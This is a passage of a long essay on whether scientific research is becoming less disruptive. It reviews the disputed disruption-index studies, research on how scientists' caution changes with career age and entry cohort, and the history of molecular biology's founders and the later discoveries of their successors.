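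Park and colleagues argued that their results counted against the low-hanging fruit explanation, because the index fell in every field and different fields were unlikely to run out of easy problems at the same rate. This is not very convincing, because their main comparison used only four broad areas, such as "physical sciences", and each contains specialties of every age. A change in how scientists cite would also lower the index everywhere at once, and critics soon argued that such a change, along with faulty data, explained the decline.

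The problem with the data is that some papers have no references in the database. If the reference list of the paper in the example above were missing, no later paper would be recorded as citing those references. *B* and *R* would then be zero, and all eight papers that cite the work would count towards *F*. The score would rise from 0.4 to 8/8, or 1, only because of the missing data.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 from a chart in the original study, although the study's averages included them. When they removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. In SciSciNet, a database they used for further checks, 97 per cent of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. They looked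 up a random hundred of these, and 93 did cite earlier work. Because such gaps are more common in records of older papers, the average score would fall over time even if science stayed the same.

Longer reference lists cause a different problem, which Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) first described in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*. The average paper in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. As everyone cites more, a paper's references collect more citations from people who have no connection with the paper. If ten more papers cite only the references in the example, *R* rises from 2 to 12, and the score falls from 0.4 to 4/20, or 0.2, even though citations to the paper itself have not changed.

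In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) simulated a growing literature with no change in how innovative the papers were. The index fell about as much as in the real data, and it began to rise when they stopped the reference lists from growing. They also compared ordinary articles in the journal *PNAS* with its longer online articles, which were similar but had 39 per cent more references. The longer articles had scores slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference. In 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, they found that the trend was "at the level of noise" once they allowed for factors such as the length of reference lists.

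The simulation is good evidence that citation inflation can produce a decline, but it can't show how much of the real decline inflation caused. The study of real papers begins in 1995, after the steepest part of the fall. Inflation of this kind also pulls both positive and negative scores towards zero, so it can't turn a disruptive paper into a consolidating one. The shares with *D* above zero in Chu and Evans's data are therefore less affected than the averages. Longer reference lists can still affect these shares, because an author who cites a work in a list of fifty papers instead of seven is more likely to cite one of its references too.

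In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) defended their original study against the charge about missing references. They pointed out that about a fifth of the SciSciNet records they could check were not research. The critics' sample included obituaries, book reviews, 456 *For Dummies* guides and some Dr. Seuss books, which have no references in the database because they never had any. The original study had relied mainly on Web of Science, a commercial database. Of the hundred papers the critics looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had the references for 45 of them.

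Park and colleagues still found a decline when they left out papers without references. In SciSciNet, the average paper dropped 15.53 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' statistical model to the Web of Science data, the index fell by 0.082, nearly the difference between an average paper (0.040) and one that won a Nobel prize (0.131).

These figures are statistically solid but can exaggerate the decline. Most papers score very close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past many others in the ranking, as Petersen and colleagues had noted. A fall of 0.082 is also far smaller than the falls of 0.36 and 0.48 in the original averages, though the comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for changes in citation practice. The critics therefore seem right that the original curves were much too steep, although missing references don't seem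 to explain the whole decline, which supports the original authors on that point.

*Nature* published both the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. The critique now had a milder title, which claimed only that errors in the data "can partially drive" the decline. But Vincent Ginis, who led the research, told VUB (2026), the university where most of the critics work, that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. He added that this doesn't mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that its team had refuted the criticism. The two sides also disagree about whether the critique holds for Web of Science. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Holst maintains that it does, while Funk replies that the critics reconstructed the data improperly.

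*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which the original authors wrote with two colleagues, lists 105 studies of the question, the large majority of which reported a decline. Many of these studies apply the same index to the same few databases and may share the same faults, so the count is weaker evidence than it seems. The list even includes the critics' preprint, because its regressions found a significant fall. Studies that don't rely on citations are more useful. One analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

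Other researchers doubt that the index measures the right thing. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) reports that Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors consider a high score in the social sciences closer to noise than to a breakthrough, because it often comes from missing citations or from old ideas under new names. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, make a similar objection to a study that used the index to compare younger and older scientists. Results about team size also conflict. Earlier research found that small teams are more disruptive, but *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026), a study of 47 million papers, finds the opposite and warns that differences in the number of references can distort such comparisons.

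A modest decline in the disruptiveness of science since 1945 seems more likely than no decline, though nobody has a reliable estimate of its size. Even if the decline were certain, it would not show whether fields become less disruptive as they age, because an average for all of science mixes old fields with new ones.

### Old fields with new problems

If the stage of a field determines what people work on, veterans should change along with everyone else. Chu and Evans checked this in electrical engineering, the largest field in their data. When the field grew tenfold, the same author's citations became about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 1 per cent of papers. The estimated effect of the field's current size on citing the most famous papers was 16 to 30 times that of its size when the author first published.

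This is evidence against a strong cohort effect, at least on whom people cite. But the comparison did not control for career age, so experience may have hidden part of the effect of entry date. Researchers may also change whom they cite more easily than which problems they work on.

A better test would use old fields that suddenly acquire new problems. Wu and colleagues list artificial intelligence research as one of the exceptions. The average disruptiveness of its papers fell from 1950 to 2014, then rose as deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, took over. Economics papers that use machine learning became more disruptive after 2010, and papers on fetal surgery became more disruptive over several decades. We would expect such rises if the supply of problems matters, though patents in artificial intelligence continued to become less disruptive.

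These averages don't show which researchers were responsible for the rise. If researchers had been cautious only because the good problems were gone, those who entered the field in the quiet years should have turned to large questions once new ones appeared. If the quiet years had made them permanently cautious, they should have carried on much as before, and newcomers should account for nearly all of the rise.

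Newcomers are usually younger than veterans, so the most informative comparison would be between veterans and people of the same career age who moved in from other fields. Both groups would face the same problems in the same year and differ mainly in where they had trained. Someone would have to read the papers to see what they set out to do, because a score based on later citations would also depend on how crowded the field had become.

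## Whether newcomers are more cautious than veterans

The claim that successors play safe is about newcomers at different dates, such as a biologist who finishes a doctorate this year and one who finished in 1960. Most studies of individual scientists instead compare people at different points in their careers, such as that new biologist and an established professor. These studies usually find newcomers more open to new ideas than veterans.

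### Planck's principle

Max Planck, a founder of quantum physics, wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents "eventually die" and a new generation grows up familiar with it. In 1978 the philosopher David Hull and two colleagues, Tessner and Diamond, tested this on Darwin's theory of evolution, using what 78 scientists wrote about it between 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* appeared, and 1869. Age seems to have been a minor factor in whether they accepted the theory. Those who rejected it were about ten years older than those who accepted it, so Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, probably goes too far in reporting that age had no influence.

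*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) reports that other tests have given the principle little support. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones did. The first chemists to adopt Antoine Lavoisier's theory of oxygen, in the 1770s, were middle-aged men with close ties to him, and younger chemists did not convert faster than older ones until after 1785.

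Hull's study cannot separate age from cohort. A sixty-year-old in 1865 had more experience than a thirty-year-old, but had also trained when most naturalists thought species were fixed. The study also measured how readily scientists accepted someone else's theory, and a naturalist could accept evolution at once but still spend a career on safe problems, such as classifying beetles.

### How scientists change over a career

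Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, followed about 1.1 million researchers who had published for at least twenty years and written at least ten papers. The works they cited were about eight years old on average early in their careers and about twelve after forty years, an increase of roughly one month per year of career. This increase appeared in every field and period in the study.

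The average age of the papers these researchers cited rose by only a month a year. It would have risen by twelve months a year if they had kept citing exactly the same papers, so they mostly kept up with their fields. As they got older, they also tended to return to familiar topics and to cover fewer of the topics that were popular in their field at the time.

In May 2026 the same three researchers and Yiling Lin published a larger study in *Science*, covering 12.5 million scientists. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, explains that they measured both *novelty*, which meant linking work that nobody had connected before, and *disruption*, which meant replacing older work, as measured by the disruption index. Novelty rose with the length of a scientist's career, while disruption fell. If both measures are right, veterans are more inventive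 than newcomers at connecting existing work but less so at replacing it.

The paper a scientist cited most often had typically appeared two years before their own first publication, according to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service. This looks like a true cohort effect, because people seem to carry the literature of their student years with them. But part of the pattern is arithmetic, since a scientist has their whole career to cite a paper that predates it and less time to cite one that appears later. Attachment to old papers also makes a scientist old-fashioned but not necessarily cautious, because the papers that founders read as students may have been bold.

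The fall in disruption bears more directly on caution, but the evidence for it is weaker. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of forty years or more, the chance of writing a paper in the most disruptive tenth dropped sharply as they got older. Larrègue and Gingras object that this drop may only reflect a change in how people cite. They point out that in the study's data, 57.5 per cent of papers from Iraq and 56 per cent from Nigeria had a positive disruption score, compared with 26.9 per cent from China. The average scientist in each of these countries had been publishing for about five years, so career age can't explain the gap, and Iraqi science is unlikely to be twice as revolutionary as Chinese science.

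Following the same people for forty years also mixes the effects of age with those of period. Reference lists grew longer over that time, which tends to lower the scores of later papers. Ranking each paper only against others from the same year would remove much of this problem. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025), which repeated the analysis with other citation measures, also calls for re-examining earlier findings that rely on the index.

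The *Science* study used a change in American law to separate the effect of veterans from the general trend. In 1994 American universities lost the power to make professors retire at 70. The study compared the references in American and British papers before and after this change, and concluded that American scientists began to cite older work because senior researchers stayed on. Larrègue and Gingras note that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, and was only about 0.3 years then. The study also had no direct data on scientists' ages, so it could not measure how much the workforce had aged.

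Cui and colleagues had earlier reported that veterans criticize younger scientists' papers more often than chance would predict, and concluded that veterans actively resist newcomers. But the software they used to classify citations counted any comparison or contrast between two works as criticism, even a neutral one. Their more useful finding is that researchers who changed institutions, took up new topics or worked with younger colleagues cited newer work than those who did not. These researchers may simply be more curious, but we would also expect this pattern if veterans lose the habit of keeping up with new work rather than the ability.

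### Who takes up new ideas

Baten (2025) explains why beginners could be better or worse than veterans at changing a field. Beginners have had little time to absorb the field's existing knowledge, but they are less tied to its established ideas and may be more willing to take risks.

Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, tracked new ideas through the text of articles rather than through citations. They searched about 20 million biomedical articles published since 1946 for words and phrases that were new at the time and later became common. The most successful, "polymerase chain reaction" (a method of copying DNA), appeared in the titles or abstracts of more than 176,000 articles. For each year, they identified who used such terms early. According to BioEd Online, younger researchers, except the very newest, did so far more than older ones.

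The study compared people working in the same year, so this result could mean either that scientists become less open to new ideas with experience or that each cohort is more open than the last. The study also measured who adopted new ideas, not who had them. A student who used the polymerase chain reaction in 1990 may have chosen it because it was the quickest way to finish a thesis. New techniques make many problems tractable, so cautious people have good reason to adopt them early.

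The articles most likely to use newer ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author. In biomedicine, the first author usually does most of the work and the last author runs the laboratory. So the veteran may have chosen the new idea, or the newcomer may have chosen it but needed a veteran willing to fund it.

A study of 5.6 million biomedical articles from 1980 to 2009 also found that scientists are most creative early in their careers. In Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers*, Bruce Weinberg, who co-wrote the study, described earlier findings on age and innovation as "all over the map". One reason for the mixed findings may be that young scientists' ideas spread differently. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, also on biomedical research, found that young innovators' ideas were adopted most by people close to them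 in the research network, while more distant scientists were most likely to adopt the ideas of people in mid-career. Measuring boldness by how widely an idea spreads may therefore underrate newcomers.

### After a leading scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues studied a different kind of newcomer, scientists who move into a subfield new to them. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They defined each scientist's subfields by how similar articles were in their keywords, titles and abstracts, not by who cited or worked with whom. They compared these subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

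After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer articles in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more. The increase grew over time, and after five years it fully made up for the collaborators' decline. It was also concentrated in important work. Non-collaborators published about 38 per cent more articles that ranked in the most cited 1 per cent, but no more that ranked in the least cited quarter.

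Most of the increase came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than from the star's old competitors. Azoulay and colleagues stress that these people were "not necessarily novice scientists". Among the subfields' articles whose authors they could trace, about half were by people who had never published in the subfield before, but only about 1 per cent were by people who had never published anywhere. The true share of beginners is probably higher, because the researchers traced authors through a list of medical school faculty, which would leave out most students. Still, the study measures the effect of changing fields better than the effect of youth, two things Kuhn grouped together when he remarked that revolutionaries are very young or very new to a field.

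The outsiders kept to the subfield's main topics but drew on different sources. The number of articles that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by about 14 per cent, while the number that cited at least some of its earlier work did not rise. The new articles also drew on more recent research. But they did not score as especially disruptive, and Azoulay and colleagues describe them as many small revolutions that did not necessarily displace earlier approaches, so outsiders seem to renew a mature subfield without founding it again.

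Few of the 452 stars could have blocked outsiders directly. Only three had recently sat on the panels that judge NIH grants, and another three had been journal editors. Entry by outsiders rose most after the deaths of the most eminent stars, which suggests that outsiders had not wanted to challenge them. The stars' collaborators may have kept some outsiders out afterwards. Entry rose less where more collaborators sat on grant panels or wrote journal editorials, although these differences were not always statistically clear.

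This partly supports Young and Weimer's view that a dominant figure constrains a field. But they expected a founder's followers to become bolder after the founder was gone, and in these subfields the closest followers mostly published less. The stars were also not necessarily founders. Many worked in subfields of a mature science, which outsiders with their own laboratories could enter. A very young field may have few people nearby who could do the same.

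### Newcomers at different dates

Two studies compare entry cohorts directly, and both suggest that later ones are more cautious, at least in how far they move between subjects.

In *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023), Yang, Ke and colleagues measured how scientists change topics. Their main data came from the journals of the American Physical Society, which gave each paper up to five subject codes. They kept 25,245 authors with at least ten papers.

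The first of their two measures, *exploration propensity*, is the share of a scientist's papers that cover at least one area missing from that scientist's previous five papers. The second, *exploration distance*, is the average distance between the topics of each paper and those of the five before it. Two topics are close if they tend to appear alongside the same other topics. For example, a move from statistics to machine learning is short, while one from acoustics to lasers is long. Someone who often makes short moves will score high on propensity and low on distance.

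Yang and colleagues compared the first fifteen years of work by physicists who began their careers in 1985–89, 1990–94 and 1995–99. The three groups entered unfamiliar areas about equally often, but the later groups stayed closer to their earlier work when they did. The groups had equal experience but worked in different calendar years, so changes in journals, funding or physics itself could explain the result just as well as date of entry. The comparison also included only physicists whose careers lasted at least fifteen years, so stricter selection of the later groups might explain some of the difference.

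By the same measures, physicists changed areas less often as they gained experience but moved farther when they did. Newcomers were therefore more cautious than veterans in how far they moved, but bolder in how often. Some of the early fall in frequency comes from the method, because almost any area counts as new for someone with only one or two earlier papers.

Scientists who made frequent, short moves also received the most citations. Yang and colleagues call them "conservative adventurers" and found that they went on to receive up to 19 per cent more citations per paper than otherwise similar scientists who moved rarely but far. If newcomers or their supervisors know this, shorter moves may be a sensible response to the incentives in science. But only about 14 per cent of physicists fitted the description, so most either had not noticed the advantage or did not act on it.

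Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, covered a much longer period, with 49 million publications by 3 million scientists from 1900 to 2020. They wanted to compare how widely scientists range across fields, but a simple count of fields favours people who publish a lot. So they measured how quickly the count grows as a scientist publishes more:

*F* ~ *N*^*β*

The relation *F* ~ *N*^*β* means that the number of different fields a scientist's papers cover (*F*) grows in proportion to the number of papers published so far (*N*) raised to the power *β*. If *β* were 1, doubling the number of papers would double the number of fields, and if it were 0, the scientist would never enter a new field.

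Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, had a *β* of 0.72. Each time his output doubled, the number of fields he worked in grew by a factor of 2^0.72, or an increase of about 65 per cent. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had a *β* of 0.23, so the same doubling added only about 17 per cent more fields.

Lin and colleagues define generalists as the quarter of scientists with the highest *β*. They grouped scientists by the year they entered science and the discipline of their first paper, and found that the share of generalists among entrants had fallen in all ten disciplines they examined. It fell most in the natural sciences and more gradually in the social sciences.

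This is the broadest evidence that later cohorts work differently from earlier ones. But Lin and colleagues, too, compared people who lived through different times, so the decline may be a response to changing conditions rather than a lasting effect of training. Jones's burden of knowledge would produce such a decline, since people who need longer to learn one field have less time to enter another. Also, far fewer people published several papers in 1900 than in 2000, and those who did may have been unusual.

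Ranging widely also doesn't mean asking large questions. A scientist who spent forty years on the origin of life could have a low *β*, while one who applied a single statistical method to small problems in a dozen fields could have a high one. Lin and colleagues report that generalists wrote more of the most disruptive papers, but that finding again relies on the disputed index.

They also looked at age, using 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years. Disruptiveness fell with age in every group, although the paper's abstract describes generalists as sustaining innovation and specialists as showing the usual decline. Generalists started higher and fell more slowly. Late in their careers, they were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper as specialists were at the start of theirs. Some of this may be circular, because *β* covers the whole career. People who keep entering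 new fields in their sixties count as generalists partly for that reason, so we can't tell whether an early taste for variety slowed their decline.

### What students take from their advisers

If generalists are becoming rarer, one reason could be that specialists train more specialists. Lin and colleagues compared *β* for 87,840 scientists and their main advisers and found that students tended to resemble their advisers. The resemblance was weaker for an adviser's later students and when the adviser was much more senior than the student.

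Lin and colleagues think that advisers pass on their style to students and that differences in style may therefore accumulate over generations. But students may instead choose advisers whose style already suits them, which was also a problem for Berkes and colleagues' finding about interdisciplinary work. Students may also resemble their advisers because they work on the same subject. In particle physics, for example, a student and an adviser will probably both stay in a few fields because experiments take years and need specialized equipment.

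Even if advisers shape their students, the influence should fade unless something renews it. Suppose, for illustration, that a student picks up 30 per cent of whatever makes the adviser different from the average scientist. The student's own students would then pick up 9 per cent, and the generation after that less than 3 per cent. A founder's taste for large questions or a specialist's narrowness would nearly vanish within three academic generations. For a field to keep getting narrower, specialists would also have to get more of the jobs or train more students. Lin and colleagues found that specialists published more papers a year than generalists throughout their careers, which would help them do both.

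Advisers can affect how students write without changing how they think. The *Science* study found that senior members of a team push its references towards older work. Lingfei Wu and his colleagues also compared early versions of papers with the published ones and concluded that older reviewers have a similar effect. Wu admitted to Pittwire that he now recommends twenty-year-old papers to his own students. Newcomers may therefore be less conventional than their published papers suggest. If so, their papers should become less conventional once they have their own laboratories, whereas a style learned in training should last.

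### Bolder than veterans, more cautious than earlier newcomers

Studies can find that newcomers are more open than veterans and also that recent cohorts do more incremental work than earlier ones. Suppose 20 per cent of the papers by a scientist who entered in 1960 were incremental in 1965 and 50 per cent in 1995, while the figure for a scientist who entered in 1990 was 40 per cent in 1995. The newcomer's share would be lower than the veteran's in 1995, but higher than the veteran's was at the same career stage.

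In 1995 the newcomer is 10 points less incremental than the veteran, but 20 points more incremental than the veteran was after five years of work. A survey taken in 1995 would accurately show that young scientists were bolder than old ones. A historian who compared the young scientists of 1965 with those of 1995 would also be right to conclude that caution had grown.

As in the earlier example, we can't tell from the figures whether the newcomer is cautious because of when they entered the field or because times have changed. If changing times are the cause, better conditions should encourage people of every age to do bolder research, but such conditions will help much less if the cause is how newcomers now train.

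The studies measure caution differently. Packalen and Bhattacharya measured the use of new terms, Yang and colleagues measured the distance between topics, and Lin and colleagues measured the spread across fields. A biologist who used every new technique on the same protein could score as bold on the first measure and cautious on the other two. It is fairly well established that recent entrants range less widely than earlier ones and that people early in their careers take up new ideas sooner. It is still unclear whether recent entrants also ask smaller questions, because none of these studies recorded the questions scientists asked.

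These studies also mostly compare calendar years across all of science, or across a large discipline, rather than founders and successors within one young field. A physicist who started in 1995 counts as a late entrant in Yang and colleagues' data, even if they later helped found quantum computing. Someone who entered biology in 1945 counts as an early entrant in Lin and colleagues' data, whether they joined Delbrück's phage group or a fifty-year-old botany department. If founders are bolder than successors in every field, but new fields keep appearing at a steady rate, these averages might not change at all. To detect the difference, researchers would have to date each person's entry from the start of their own field, then read what the early and late entrants were trying to find out.

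## Molecular biology during and after its founding generation

Molecular biology allows a closer comparison of founders and successors than citation data do. Several of its founders wrote down what they had hoped to find, decided in the 1960s that the search was over, and moved to other subjects. Scientists who entered the field later made discoveries that none of the founders had expected.

### The hope for new physics

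In *What Is Life?*, Schrödinger asked how something as small as a gene could stay the same for centuries. The jostling of atoms at body temperature should soon disrupt a structure made of so few of them, yet the Hapsburg family had passed on the same protruding lip for generations. Building on a model of Delbrück's, Schrödinger proposed that a gene is a large molecule whose atoms are hard to dislodge. A few kinds of unit, arranged irregularly within it, could form a code, as dots and dashes do in Morse. He also expected living matter to involve undiscovered "other laws of physics" compatible with the known ones.

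Gunther Stent, a physical chemist, joined Delbrück's group at Caltech in 1948. In *Waiting for the Paradox* (1966), he wrote that the prospect of new physical laws did more than anything else to draw physicists into biology. He called their hope quixotic because they wanted heredity to prove inexplicable by the physics they already knew.

In *Gunther Stent* (1998), an autobiographical essay, Stent recalled that his first project at Caltech was a small search of this kind. One strain of phage cannot attach to bacteria until it has been in contact with the amino acid tryptophan. Delbrück suspected, or perhaps hoped, that ordinary physical chemistry could not explain this, but Stent and the French bacteriologist Élie Wollman explained all their data with a conventional model.

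The larger search ended in the same way. By 1961, Stent wrote, biologists more or less understood how the DNA of a phage copies itself and directs the making of proteins. They had found no paradox, and the making and breaking of hydrogen bonds, the weak links that hold the two strands of DNA together, seemed enough to explain the results.

Delbrück reviewed Stent's book *The Coming of the Golden Age* in Caltech's magazine and wrote that he did not think any early member of the group had believed genetics would reveal new laws of physics. He said only a few had even found the possibility motivating. Stent was certainly one of the few, since he admitted hiding this aim from the committee that awarded his fellowship. But Delbrück's denial is hard to reconcile with the tryptophan project, or with his own article "A Physicist Looks at Biology", in which Stent found the same hope as in Schrödinger's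 book.

The group also had a more ordinary aim that all its members shared, which was to learn how a single phage particle makes about a hundred copies of itself inside a bacterium in half an hour. This was a large question about heredity, but researchers could work on it by counting viruses.

### Stent's three phases

Stent announced the end of the search in "That Was the Molecular Biology That Was", published in *Science* in 1968. He divided the field's history into phases. *"Molecular Biology"—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?* dates the romantic phase to 1938–1952, the dogmatic phase to 1953–1963 and the start of the academic phase to 1963. The romantic phase centred on Delbrück and the phage group. Watson, Crick and the "central dogma", Crick's principle that once genetic information has passed into a protein it cannot get out again, dominated the dogmatic phase. *The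 Coming of the Golden Age* added an earlier, classic period, when the gene was still an abstract concept, and captioned a picture of the 1962 Nobel ceremony "Solemn Inauguration of the Academic Period".

Stent had two main reasons for thinking the great questions had closed. Biologists could now explain in outline how genes copy themselves and how cells use them to make proteins. They could also imagine a molecular explanation for most of what remained, such as how a single fertilized cell grows into an animal with many kinds of tissue. Nobody had worked that out, but Stent no longer expected the answer to reveal new laws. He made an exception for the brain, because nobody could imagine how molecules might produce consciousness.

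By this standard, a question stops being great as soon as people can picture what an answer would look like, even if it is decades away. A student in 1968 who wanted to know how an egg becomes a frog faced an enormous unsolved problem, but not one that would have interested a romantic.

Others saw the same years very differently. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, quotes a group of British experts who said in 1968 that biology was as dynamic as physics had been in the first 25 years of the century. They were asking the government for more money, so they had reason to sound enthusiastic. Stent was about to change fields, which may have inclined him just as much to think the old one was finished.

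*From playfulness and self-centredness via grand expectations to normalisation* (Zwart, 2013) places the boundaries elsewhere. It models the field's history on Freud's stages of childhood and dates its arrival at normal science to 2003, forty years later than Stent's academic phase. Zwart relied on the lives of a few famous scientists, so this scheme is hardly firmer than Stent's, but boundaries that can differ by forty years are a poor guide to when a field's problems became small.

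Molecular biology also professionalized around the start of Stent's academic phase. *Narratives of contingency as historical evidence for philosophical arguments of contingency* (2026) describes how, in the early 1960s, a fairly small group persuaded decision-makers that molecular methods were bound to take over genetics. Governments then paid for new laboratories, staff and training programmes. The founders judged their questions closed at about the time that jobs and courses became plentiful, so the dates alone do not establish which change made the field academic.

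### Where the founders went

Delbrück began to leave phage research well before anyone had solved the problem of heredity. Around 1950, three years before the discovery of the structure of DNA, he considered phages "in good hands". He had been thinking about the senses even earlier. When Stent wrote to him in 1947 to ask about possible projects, he replied that he might study how purple bacteria respond to light.

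In the autumn of 1949, Stent recalled, Delbrück told his research fellows that the brain would be a harder problem than the gene, and made them give seminars on the senses. Stent had to present three papers on hearing, got lost after the first sentence, and decided to keep working on phage. None of the fellows followed Delbrück into the subject then. Stent and Seymour Benzer, a physicist who had mapped the inside of a gene, turned to it only in the late 1960s. Benzer studied the behaviour of fruit flies, and Stent studied the nervous system of the leech.

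Sydney Brenner, who worked with Crick in Cambridge, proposed in 1963 that their laboratory move into development and the nervous system, and soon chose the worm *C. elegans* for this work. Crick recalled that by 1966 he and Brenner thought the foundations of molecular biology were firm enough for others to fill in the details. Crick then considered the origin of life, and in 1976 moved to California to study vision and later consciousness.

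Crick's career is the best evidence that some founders had a lasting taste for unsettled fields. *Francis Crick, cross-worlds influencer* (Aicardi, 2016) shows that Crick repeatedly joined fields while they were still at the margins of established disciplines. In lectures given in 1966, he named three areas where he thought people still believed in a special life force: molecular biology, the origin of life and the higher nervous system. He had already worked on the first and later took up the other two, so the pattern is not just one that he or a biographer noticed afterwards. He wanted to prove that ordinary physics and chemistry could explain life, which is the opposite of the motive Stent described.

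Stent's move owed more to the freedom that a secure job gave him. In 1969 he was a professor at Berkeley and could spend a sabbatical year at Harvard as the oldest postdoctoral researcher in a neurobiology department, learning from its youngest faculty member. By the end of the year he had contributed nothing of value to his teacher's research. In 1949, when he was a fellow with less than a year of funding left, such an unproductive year might have ended his career. But security can't explain the whole difference, because by 1969 he also thought the problem of the gene was solved, which he had not thought in 1949.

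The founders looked for the simplest organism that showed what interested them, as they had when they chose phages, and did not seek difficulty for its own sake. Back in Berkeley, Stent and his colleagues spent about three years identifying the nerve cells that drive the muscles of a swimming leech. This was careful work on a well-defined problem, much like the phage gene mapping he had left behind.

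Some founders didn't leave. Alfred Hershey, who started the phage group with Delbrück and Luria, worked on phage DNA until he retired in the 1970s. Some non-founders left for reasons that had little to do with great questions. In *Hogness at one hundred*, the biochemist David Hogness recalls working for a dozen years on lambda, a phage with 50,000 base pairs of DNA, until there was one laboratory for every thousand base pairs, or fifty in all. That much crowding might lead anyone with a secure post to look elsewhere.

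Researchers also left because they believed the good problems were gone. In the memoir *Switching from prokaryotic molecular biology to eukaryotic molecular biology*, another biologist who changed fields recalls that opinions such as Stent's strongly influenced the people who gave up working on the bacterium *E. coli*, and that many important problems in *E. coli* were still unsolved when they left. A field can therefore lose its bolder members because they think it is exhausted, even if it is not.

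### What later researchers found

Jonathan Beckwith and colleagues isolated a single gene in 1969, the year Stent's book appeared. Genotopia's *"Recombinant Gold" teaser* calls the book's forecast one of the most spectacularly inaccurate in modern science and lists the discoveries that led to genetic engineering over the next three years. Further discoveries followed for decades.

| Discovery | Who made it | Career stage | Original project |
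|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme that cuts DNA at a specific sequence, 1970 | Hamilton Smith and Kent Wilcox | Smith was in his late thirties, a few years into a faculty post; Wilcox was a student | How a bacterium takes up and uses foreign DNA |
| Recombinant DNA, 1972 | Paul Berg, David Jackson and Robert Symons | Berg was 46 and head of his department | Using a virus to carry genes into animal cells |
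| Split genes, 1977 | Teams including Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts | Both were in their early thirties, eight or nine years after their doctorates | Mapping the genes of a virus that causes colds |
| RNA interference, 1998 | Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and colleagues | Both were in their late thirties, with their own laboratories | Why a method of silencing genes gave odd results |
| CRISPR sequences, 1987 | Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues | Ishino had just finished his doctorate | Sequencing a neighbouring gene in *E. coli* |
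| CRISPR as a tool for cutting DNA, 2012 | Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues | Both were in their forties and well established | How bacteria use RNA to defend themselves against phages |

The discovery of the cutting enzymes grew out of an unexplained result in the founders' own work. In the early 1950s Luria and Mary Human noticed that phages grown in one strain of bacteria could fail to grow in another. The Swiss microbiologist Werner Arber pursued this in the 1960s and found that bacteria cut up foreign DNA. Smith and Wilcox then came across their enzyme because phage DNA they had added to bacterial cells kept disappearing.

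Berg's project was more ambitious from the start. Renato Dulbecco, one of Delbrück's research fellows in 1949, had taught him to work with animal viruses, and Berg planned to use one to bring new genes into animal cells. His team joined bacterial and phage genes to the virus's DNA. Like the founders who moved, he already had a secure post and had recently changed subject.

The discovery of split genes overturned an assumption from the dogmatic phase. In a 1957 lecture, Crick had supposed that the sequence of a gene corresponds to the sequence of its protein, so biologists expected a gene to be one continuous stretch of DNA. The two teams found that a single RNA message from the virus matched several separate stretches. The cell copies the whole length into RNA, cuts out the parts in between, now called introns, and joins the rest. This was an anomaly in Kuhn's sense, and it almost immediately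 raised the much larger question of when introns arose. In *The Philosophical Approach*, Gitschier talks with the biologist Ford Doolittle about his 1978 proposal that introns existed before complex cells evolved.

Researchers discovered RNA interference in Brenner's worm. They were silencing genes by injecting RNA that would pair with a gene's message and block it. As a control, they injected RNA with the same sequence as the message, which could not pair with it, but this silenced the gene too. Fire, who had worked in Brenner's Cambridge group, and Mello found that double-stranded RNA was far more effective than either strand alone. Small amounts of it had probably contaminated the earlier injections. Cells turned out to have a previously unknown system for silencing genes.

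CRISPR was first found in *E. coli*, the organism that many founders had abandoned. Ishino's team reported unusual repeated sequences next to the gene they were studying but did not know what the repeats did. Francisco Mojica found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe as a doctoral student in Spain. In 2005 he proposed that they help microbes fight viruses, because the DNA between the repeats often matched phage DNA. Scientists at a company that supplied bacteria to yoghurt makers confirmed this in 2007. Charpentier and Doudna's groups then showed how to direct one of the system's enzymes to a chosen DNA sequence.

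None of these discoveries required new laws of physics, so Stent was right about the question that mattered most to him. But he wrongly assumed that everything else would be detail. Most of the people in the table started with a tractable problem, and several with a minor one, yet their results changed what other biologists could do and what they thought a gene was.

However, the table lists winners chosen in hindsight, as histories of founders do. Thousands of other researchers mapped genes in the same years and produced maps but no comparable discovery. The examples show that someone who begins with a small question may still reach an important answer, but not that routine projects are a better bet than bold ones.

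### Brenner's second thoughts

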